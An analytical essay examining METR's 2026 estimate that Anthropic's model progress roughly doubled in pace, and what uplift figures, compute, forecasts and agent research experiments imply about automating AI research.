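Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff examining Anthropic from the inside. They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures:

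| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |
| Index growth, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Index growth, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Index growth, all developers' models included | 1.4x |

The overall judgement compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. The index, AECI, is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding than Epoch's index and more tasks where the model must take many steps by itself. Those skills matter for speeding up AI research, but an index built around them could also rise faster than general ability.

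Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each unreleased model from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it. Outsiders see only public launches, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only those dates could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old rate. Including the internal models made that harder to argue and raised the estimate to 1.9x, from 1.7x in one of Anthropic's system cards.

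The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x understates the uncertainty. It covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is spread. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The benchmark evidence alone is therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace.

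METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. In that case, 1.4x is probably more accurate. The second is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

METR settled on "about twice" using both the index and other evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying that the information could speed up other developers. Readers can therefore examine some fairly weak benchmark figures but have to take the stronger case on trust.

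Several facts support giving METR a good deal of that trust. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But the team wasn't unanimous, and it didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

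*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR foresaw no major bottleneck over the next year, including in computing power or data. This is evidence against versions of the lasting bottleneck in which scarce compute soon halts the gains, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A bottleneck in that work could easily appear after the year the forecast covers.

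### What Anthropic had said in August

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI below 2. METR also read a private version, whose central estimate was just under 2, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

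The public wording was as consistent with 1.4 as with 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

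### One average, several histories

An average over a year doesn't show how the pace changed during that year. If Anthropic's models gained 1.9 times as much as in earlier years, they may have improved at 1.9 times the old pace throughout. But the pace could also have climbed steadily from 1.0 times the old pace in October 2025 to 2.8 times in October 2026. The year's total gain would be the same, but in the second case progress would now be faster and still speeding up.

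A one-off jump could also account for part of the total. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview about 5.8 index points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. A jump of that size would make a year's progress about 1.4 times normal even if the underlying pace hadn't changed. Opus 4.7, which came out days after Mythos Preview was announced, was within about a point of the old trend.

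To test for acceleration, Epoch AI has fitted capability scores with several shapes, including a straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic and an exponential. A bend means that the pace changed once and then held, while the curves mean that it is still rising. The estimated speedup also depends on where the bend is placed. In April, Anthropic's own analysis gave a speedup of 1.86x with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28x with the bend one model later. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off leap, but one year of models is too little data to show whether the new pace is steady or rising, which is what would most help someone choose between the three long-run views.

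### From a doubled pace back to researcher uplift

Cotra's conversion of a doubled pace into a researcher uplift of 4 to 9 starts by separating software from training compute. Their growth rates add up to the growth in what forecasters call effective compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra. Let w be the share of the old growth that came from software and p the new pace relative to the old one. Software progress must then speed up by

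s = 1 + (p − 1)/w

For p = 2, the required software speedup, s, is 2.5 if software supplied two thirds of the old growth and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra uses 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of researcher uplift, so speeding up software by a factor of s requires an uplift of s².

Squaring magnifies any error in the estimate of the pace. With w at two thirds, the figures from METR's different analyses imply very different uplifts:

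| Pace of capability progress | Software progress | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.15x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.9x | 2.35x | 5.5x |
| 2.9x | 3.85x | 15x |

The conversion also assumes that a one-point increase on the index represents the same gain in effective compute anywhere on the scale.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The staff still grows at about its old rate, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace.

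By a rough calculation, the uplift needed to keep software progress at twice its old rate rises quickly. The calculation assumes, as Cunningham and colleagues do, that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple each year. After five months at the doubled rate, researchers have used up ten months' worth of ideas, but their ordinary inputs have grown for only five months, leaving them short by a factor of 3^(5/12), or about 1.6. Since labour counts only as its square root, uplift must grow by a factor of about 2.5 to make up the shortfall, from 4 to 10. After a full year it would have to be 36.

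On these assumptions, even an unchanged doubling time in late 2027 would be a sign of rapidly growing uplift. A return to the old pace wouldn't show that AI had stopped helping, since progress could slow even with an uplift of 10 if ideas got harder to find fast enough.

### The twelvefold self-report

In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up by about 12x on average. Cotra notes that this closely matches an uplift of 10, but METR treats the figure as very loose evidence.

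The match only weakly supports the conversion. The uplift of 10 comes from a range of about 1 to 15, before allowing for harder ideas, so many poll results would have seemed to agree with the conversion. The poll also asked about speed rather than value. In METR's spring survey of technical workers, the median answer about speed was 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as the median answers about value. Dividing 12x by that ratio would reduce it to about 6x to 8x, before allowing for people overestimating the speed itself.

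If 12x were the true uplift on everything researchers do, Greenblatt's rule for converting uplift into progress would put the pace at almost 3x, at the edge of what METR considers plausible. The increase over time may be more informative than the level. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers gave an average of 2.5x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the average for Mythos Preview soon afterwards was 4x. If staff exaggerate by a constant factor, the ratio between polls is still accurate, and uplift has tripled since the Mythos poll. But different people answered differently worded questions, so the factor may well have changed.

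### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. The estimate doesn't apply to the whole year's extra progress, because other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

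Progress had sped up by a similar amount before, when AI contributed little to research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Laboratories can make fast progress with a new method until they use up its easy gains. A speedup of this kind in 2025 or 2026 would look the same on the index as one caused by help from AI, especially since reinforcement learning works best on the well-specified tasks that the index measures.

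Mythos Preview illustrates the difficulty. It accounts for part of the steeper trend, but Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, though Anthropic didn't publish the details. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute, partly because the model cost about five times as much to use. METR's later finding makes training compute a less likely explanation for the whole year, but it doesn't show that AI made the early 2026 advances that Anthropic credited to people.

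### Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli accepts that AI made the researchers more productive, but argues that Anthropic would have responded by giving them more compute for experiments, and that this compute explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute.

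The derivation starts from Greenblatt's rule that software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is labour and C is experiment compute. A laboratory should keep adding compute until one more unit is no longer worth its price. In this formula, the value of one more unit depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI multiplies labour by K and the price of compute stays the same, the laboratory restores the old ratio by multiplying compute by K as well. Progress is then multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%.

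Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. AI labour accounts for 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration, experiment compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, highlights some supporting interviews. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Trying ten ideas instead of one increases demand for compute. Another researcher felt limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

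The weakest assumption is that compute has a constant price. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each further unit probably costs more. According to Barlark, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling in quantity for labour's share of the joint gain to reach 80%. Anthropic might also have adjusted slowly, but labour's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal change after a year. A labour exponent near 0.9 would also favour AI, though Tadepalli doubts it is that high because laboratories spend less on staff than on experiment compute.

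The argument is about what a sensible company would do, and doesn't show that Anthropic increased its experiment compute in this way. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include training and serving customers as well as experiments, and growth that was already under way before October 2025 is part of the old pace. For Tadepalli to be right, experiment compute must have grown faster than it used to. Anthropic has proposed regularly publishing how laboratories allocate their compute, and a series going back to 2024 would largely settle whether that happened.

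The two percentages also measure somewhat different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the full 80%, in the sense that without it Anthropic would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. The 44% is the part that would have remained if someone had held experiment compute to its old growth rate, which is why Tadepalli thinks the split supports regulating research compute. The split also matters for forecasts, because better models can keep multiplying the labour, while chips and money may run short.

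If Tadepalli is right, researcher uplift is also much lower than Cotra's conversion implies. If AI and the compute it attracted raised the pace to 1.8x, which is 80% of the increase in a doubling, software progress would be 2.2 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule, that requires an uplift of 4.2 if experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, but only 2.2 if compute grew to match. The lower figure is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output. It also fits better with Claude leading only 26% of the research work. Under fixed proportions, people would have to do the other 74% about 1.6 times as fast as before, compared with about three times as fast for an uplift of 4.2.

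This seems the most natural way to reconcile the measurements. An uplift of between 2 and 3 fits the code counts, the share of work that Claude leads, and a doubled pace, whereas 10 fits only the doubled pace and the Slack poll. The agreement could still be a coincidence, because all these figures have wide error bars.

### What forecasters had expected

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. This was consistent with Greenblatt's guess for Redwood Research that spring that researcher uplift was about 1.55x. Todd also reported estimates of a 1.6x gain in labour and a 1.2x gain in overall progress, and heard a similar figure from the AI Futures Project. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* projected that AI would not be able to double the speed of research at AI companies until early 2028 if progress continued at its existing rate.

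METR's central estimates put AI's contribution to the pace of progress at about 1.8x, well above all the forecasts for 2026. If we instead use the 1.4x figure that includes every developer's models, AI's contribution would be 1.3x, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Also using Tadepalli's split would lower it to about 1.2x, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right. So the forecast was probably too low, but we can be sure of that only if we accept METR's judgement on both the size and the cause of the acceleration.

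The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, did better. In it, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Those multipliers are for software progress, so they should be compared with 2.2x rather than 1.8x. That would put Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026, though Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead. If one counts only AI's direct contribution to labour, with no extra compute, the multiplier is about 1.5x and the scenario's forecast was more than half a year too early.

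This is a better result than most critics of the scenario would have predicted in 2025. But a correct multiplier of 2 or 3 is weak evidence for the later multipliers of 25x and above, because people who expect the gains to level off at 3x could have agreed with the scenario up to this point.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every author now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. Greenblatt had said he would make this kind of update if uplift turned out to be 4x. But most of the change in the forecasts depends on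 AI having caused the acceleration, and the evidence for that is almost entirely redacted.

### Whether the small readings of 2025 misled people

Anyone who took METR's first trial as a sign that AI wouldn't speed up research by the end of 2026 was probably wrong, and the trial didn't justify that conclusion even at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in early 2025 thought there was a 20% chance that a leading laboratory's pace of research would double by late 2026. Suppose they also thought the trial had a 70% chance of a low result if the doubling was coming and a 90% chance if it wasn't. A low result should then have lowered their 20% to about 16%, so someone who went down to 2% overreacted to the evidence, whatever happened later.

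The trial may have done more harm through its finding that developers overestimated their gains, which people then used to discount later reports from AI companies. Todd cites the trial as a reason for scepticism about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Some discount was reasonable, but an error as large as the developers' would reduce 4x only to 2.7x, and Greenblatt and Todd preferred estimates of about 1.6x. A larger discount needed support from other evidence, such as the models' failures on long tasks.

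The argument that small early readings are compatible with a later acceleration has held up fairly well, although many who made it were also surprised. Greenblatt never took small gains as evidence against a later acceleration, but still expected progress in 2026 to be slower than it seems to have been. The argument from Amdahl's law was a good reason not to conclude too much about the long run, but it did not help people predict when an acceleration would come. Someone who expected small readings to continue until nearly all research was automated would have been slow to notice that the pace at one laboratory had roughly doubled.

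## What the work still done by people reveals

Two laboratories can have the same researcher uplift but very different prospects. Suppose that at both, AI does half of the research almost instantly and people do the rest, so uplift is 2. At the first laboratory, AI passes a third of the tests based on work that people still do, up from a tenth a year earlier. At the second, it passes a twentieth, and that hasn't changed in two years. This difference doesn't affect uplift yet, because nobody would rely on a tool that works a third of the time. But it is much better evidence about the next few years than a more exact measurement of uplift would be.

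The three invented paths from earlier also have the same uplift at the second date, and diverge only because the share of work still done by people then falls to different levels. People who expect a lasting bottleneck expect this share to stop falling, while those who expect abrupt or smooth acceleration expect it to keep falling. Telling the two kinds of acceleration apart therefore requires measuring uplift at the same time as the share. Low uplift when AI already does most of the work would favour abrupt over smooth acceleration, because most of the gain would still be to come.

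Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, but this figure doesn't show what the other 74% consists of or how close AI is to doing it.

### The last one per cent

Steve Newman's 2025 post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* starts from the variety of activities in AI research. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and try models out informally. Newman expected new activities to keep appearing. Suppose there are 200 activities and people still do ten of them at the old speed. If those ten made up 1% of the work before AI, research can't speed up more than 100-fold (1/0.01), however fast AI does the other 190.

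The AI 2027 scenario assumes speedups of up to 2000x. If AI does its share instantly, the formulas for the maximum uplift show how much of an old 40-hour week could still need a person at each of the scenario's later stages:

| Speedup in the scenario | Most that people can still do, fixed proportions | Most that people can still do, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25x | 4% (1.6 hours) | 20% (8 hours) |
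| 250x | 0.4% (10 minutes) | 6.3% (2.5 hours) |
| 2000x | 0.05% (72 seconds) | 2.2% (54 minutes) |

The scenario's forecasters expected some substitution. They imagined an AI that chooses experiments superbly but doesn't help carry them out, work that takes half of researchers' time. Its better choices could still more than double the pace of progress. Newman answered that research has far more than two parts and that overall progress isn't the product of progress in each. Choosing experiments well is also an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire some time after it can carry them out. Substitution makes the scenario much less demanding, as the last column shows, but 54 minutes a week is still very little.

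The figures in both columns also hold only if researchers move to whatever work remains. If only a few specialists can do the ten resistant activities, and they were already busy all week, then under fixed proportions the laboratory gets no speedup until it hires or trains more of them. A resistant 1% of the work could therefore keep the speedup below the limit of 100.

The main reply to this objection is that, in AI 2027, AI reaches a milestone only when its weakest relevant capability is good enough, so the ten resistant activities would delay a milestone rather than limit the speedup after it. Newman accepted in the comments that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But the milestones cover only the work that researchers and engineers at AI companies do now, and one of the forecasters thought it made sense to treat data collection separately. A slow task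 outside that definition could still limit progress after AI reaches the milestone.

The forecasters were very unsure how long the milestones would take to reach. They gave a 15% chance that people without AI help would need no extra time to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, their median estimate was four years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

Newman proposed listing every activity in AI research and counting how many AI speeds up by 1.1x, 1.5x or 2x. An overall uplift of 1.5x could come from a tenfold speedup on 37% of the work or from a 1.5x speedup on all of it. If modest gains keep spreading to new kinds of work, that would be evidence against a lasting bottleneck. Evidence for one would be large gains that stay within the same few activities, or people having to supervise AI as closely as before.

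In 2025 Newman knew of no serious attempt at such a list. Anthropic's 378 categories of research task are now a good start, but they may be too broad. AI could speed up every category by 1.5x by instantly doing the easy third of the work in each, and still be no closer to doing the rest.

### Timing the climb

Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of research activities, ordered roughly by how hard they seem to automate: engineering, running experiments, ideation, and strategy. Ideation includes proposing experiments and drawing lessons from results. Strategy means setting priorities and directing whole research campaigns.

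If AI stalled for a long time below one of the upper rungs, that would suggest a lasting bottleneck. A steady climb would be consistent with either smooth or abrupt acceleration. Uplift would rise noticeably with each rung if acceleration is smooth, but would stay modest until AI reached the top if it is abrupt.

Researchers could track AI's progress from engineering up to strategy by recording when it first passes a fixed test for each kind of work. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for running experiments, and none for ideation or strategy. A realistic test of ideation or strategy would need a laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep these private, and if one published them, later models might be trained on the answers.

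The dates would also be rough. The rungs overlap, since designing a new software system can take more sophistication than running a simple experiment. AI reaches a rung much earlier if it has to succeed only half the time rather than 99% of the time. And four rungs provide only three intervals to extrapolate from.

The warning that evidence from the top rungs may arrive only shortly before full automation is more serious. One reason is that judging a research strategy can take as long as carrying it out. Meanwhile, AI's success on the lower rungs may be speeding up AI development. Suppose each rung would take a year at the old pace, but the pace doubles after AI reaches the second rung and doubles again after the third. AI then reaches the third rung in six months and the fourth, the top one, in another three. A year-long trial of AI's research strategy that began when AI reached the second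 rung would end three months after AI reached the top.

Partial success is worth measuring even when AI is still far from doing a job unaided. An AI that fails at a research project may fail in the first hour or the last, and the point where it fails can change long before anyone would delegate the whole project to it.

### Whether AI takes the easily checked work first

Sceptics argue that early progress is weak evidence about the remaining work because AI has taken the tasks whose results are easy to check. There is a good technical reason to expect this, since reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can score code or mathematics within seconds, but nobody can score the choice of a new research direction that quickly. If that is the main obstacle, how fast AI automated the first half of research is a poor guide to the second half.

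Testing the argument requires measurements on both kinds of work. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's findings from November. Horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

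The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Human times are a particular problem for long tasks because timing people on them is expensive. In the January version of its task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

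Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time people need for it. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It rises fairly steadily with each doubling above 30 minutes. So the flat range below 30 minutes doesn't explain the recent growth in horizons, at least if the pattern holds for the longest tasks.

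None of this shows that AI is getting better at work that is hard to check, but Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a low level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings are compatible, because a model's proposals can improve for some time before any of them is worth using, and none of that improvement would show up in measured uplift.

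### Agents with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 experiment that tested the upper rungs more directly. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. They asked at least one author of each paper to grade the agent's version as a conference submission. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

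The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the resulting papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents partly succeeded at ideation. The reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early ones, but the agents were poor at deciding what to do next. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours on weak evidence and never tried a new one, though it had 110 hours left. When an AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than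 half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its developer's own software. The new model had most of the same problems, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days and found better data. The failures are therefore less likely to have come from one badly designed setup.

The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the versions they were grading. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. Toner and Newman are also co-authors, so the paper isn't fully independent of the CSET report. The agents may also have been weaker than those inside the laboratories. Anthropic had limited what its stronger public model, Fable 5, could do on frontier AI research, so the team couldn't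 use it.

The failure is also hard to interpret because the original authors had worked on their papers for months. Even a model with a 27-hour horizon should usually fail at a task that takes a skilled person months, whether or not a program can check the answer. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of open-endedness from the effect of length. The unspent time and money suggest that poor judgement was at least part of the problem. METR's philosophical arguments help separate the two effects, because scoring an argument presumably doesn't take months and models still did worse than people. A better test would pair tasks of similar length, one easy to check and one not, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

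In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence for a gap is fairly good, but their evidence that it is growing is weaker, because they point to the two rejected papers and one round of results can't show a trend. They plan to repeat the experiments regularly with better models, which could show whether the gap is growing.

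Even a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended work wouldn't by itself imply a lasting bottleneck. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months on checkable work and every 7.2 months on open-ended work. The ratio between the two horizons would double every 7.2 months, but AI would still complete longer and longer open-ended tasks, so the gap would delay full automation without preventing it. The evidence would support a lasting bottleneck only if performance on open-ended work leveled off while performance on checkable work kept rising.

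Some open-ended work could also become checkable if AI could judge research reliably, because companies could then train models on its judgements. In the experiment, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same AI reviewers a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers would show whether they can tell them apart.

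It is also unclear how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on raising a well-defined score, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory that mostly works on raising scores could get a large speedup from agents that can't write a good conference paper. Taking the two rejections as evidence of a lasting bottleneck assumes that progress at the frontier requires the kind of judgement the agents lacked.

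### Signs inside the companies

AI companies can observe the remaining share without building tests at all. Toner and colleagues list several workplace indicators, which have the advantage of reflecting real use but usually change only after AI has become able to do the work. The three views predict roughly the following:

| Indicator | Abrupt acceleration | Smooth acceleration | Lasting bottleneck |
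|---|---|---|---|
| Size of delegated tasks | Keeps growing, with modest uplift until late | Keeps growing, and uplift grows with it | Levels off, at least for open-ended work |
| Compute for AI-designed experiments | Small for a long time, then nearly all | Rises steadily | Settles at a partial share |
| Hiring of researchers | Strong until late, then stops | Shifts gradually from engineers to scientists, then slows | Continues for the work AI can't do |
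| New work that only people can do | AI soon takes it over | Appears, but takes less time each year | Appears as fast as old work disappears |

Companies can record how long each task they give to AI would have taken a person, and how often someone has to step in. Toner and colleagues also suggest estimating the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with those that benchmarks would imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 27-hour horizon on benchmarks therefore does not show that researchers can hand over most three-day jobs.

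Even a large gap needn't matter much in the long run if its ratio stays constant. If the horizon on real work stayed at one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, and both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. But the gap was growing, which is more important than its size. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but if this continued for a year or two, it would be some of the best evidence for a lasting bottleneck.

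People's habits could also produce this pattern. A researcher may split a two-day job into ten pieces because small pieces are easier to check, and the records would show ten short tasks even if AI could have done the whole job. A company could test for this by occasionally also giving the agent the whole job.

Compute is scarce, so the amount that managers give to experiments designed by AI shows how far they trust its judgement. To measure this, a company would have to label each experiment by who designed it and add up the compute. A count of experiments would be misleading because agents can run thousands of tiny ones. The labels will often be debatable. For example, if an agent proposes ten experiments and a person picks one, the person may have supplied most of the judgement.

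Researchers may also trust AI less or more than its ability warrants. To check this, the company could fund a random sample of the AI proposals its researchers rejected and compare the results with those of the proposals they chose. If the rejected proposals did about as well, human selection would be adding little, and the share of work that still needs people would be smaller than it looked.

If a company lays off junior engineers while recruiting research scientists, it may expect to automate engineering soon but not ideation. Continued hiring is much weaker evidence about automation. If uplift is 10, each new researcher adds as much as ten used to, so a company has more reason to hire people until it no longer needs them. A hiring boom is therefore compatible with all three views. A company could also stop hiring because it is short of money, or keep idle researchers on staff so that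 competitors can't hire them. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation is fast, hiring figures may not change until after employees have little left to do.

The CSET workshop's "expanding pie", in which new tasks for people appear as AI takes over others, is the hardest possibility to detect with uplift figures but the easiest to detect by asking researchers what they do. A company could ask its researchers every few months how they spend their time and record which tasks didn't exist a year earlier. The important comparison is between how fast new tasks appear and how fast AI takes over tasks of every kind.

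Suppose AI takes over half of the work still done by people each year, and new tasks for people add back 10% of the total. People's share then settles at 20%, because half of 20% is 10%. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, uplift can never exceed 5. If new tasks added back only 2%, the share would settle at 4% and the limit would be 25. Someone who tracked only the previous year's tasks would see rapid automation in both cases but miss the new tasks that limit uplift.

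Some new work is temporary. Many researchers now spend time dividing jobs into pieces for agents and checking the results, and better agents may need less of this. The surveys should also record how long each new task lasts before AI takes it over. If new tasks used to last two years and now last six months, people who expect a lasting bottleneck would need to explain why the next ones will last longer. Acceleration would be harder to argue for if new tasks kept lasting two years while models improved quickly at everything else.

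## Whether extra research labour still buys progress

If AI takes over the last research task that people still do, the research workforce can grow as fast as the software improves. Progress will keep speeding up only if the extra labour keeps producing enough progress. If a shortage of compute delays experiments, or the remaining ideas are very hard to find, the pace could jump once and then level off or fall. Uplift figures measure how much more research people do, so they provide almost no evidence about how much progress the extra research brings.

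*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort (labour and experiment compute combined), and more effort produces better models. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of this loop.

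| Link | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models give more labour | Each gain in ability adds more uplift than the last | Uplift levels off while models improve | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour gives more effort | Researchers learn more from each experiment | Experiments queue for compute, or agents duplicate work | Stronger than expected, but compute may still be a bottleneck |
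| More effort gives better models | New methods open up easy gains | Ideas get harder to find faster than effort grows | A little stronger than expected |

Davidson updated strongly towards full automation coming soon, because AI was better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. Davidson updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation until AI is superintelligent, and thinks one may or may not happen. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

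### How much labour a better model provides

According to figures published by OpenAI and reported in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. The median researcher's daily AI use would have cost over $600 at public prices. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses puts the July figure at around $150. Willison's best guess is that the jump came when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said that Astra raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months.

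This fits Davidson's impression that a moderate gain in ability led to a large gain in labour. But spending measures what researchers use, not what they achieve with it. Spending can also rise because a new model costs more to run or because the company relaxes its limits. The 3.1 agent-workdays don't imply an uplift of 4.1 either, since some of the agents' work may be worth very little.

After full automation, research labour would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person eight hours, so OpenAI could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models. But even 2 million would be hundreds of times the research staff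 of any AI company.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

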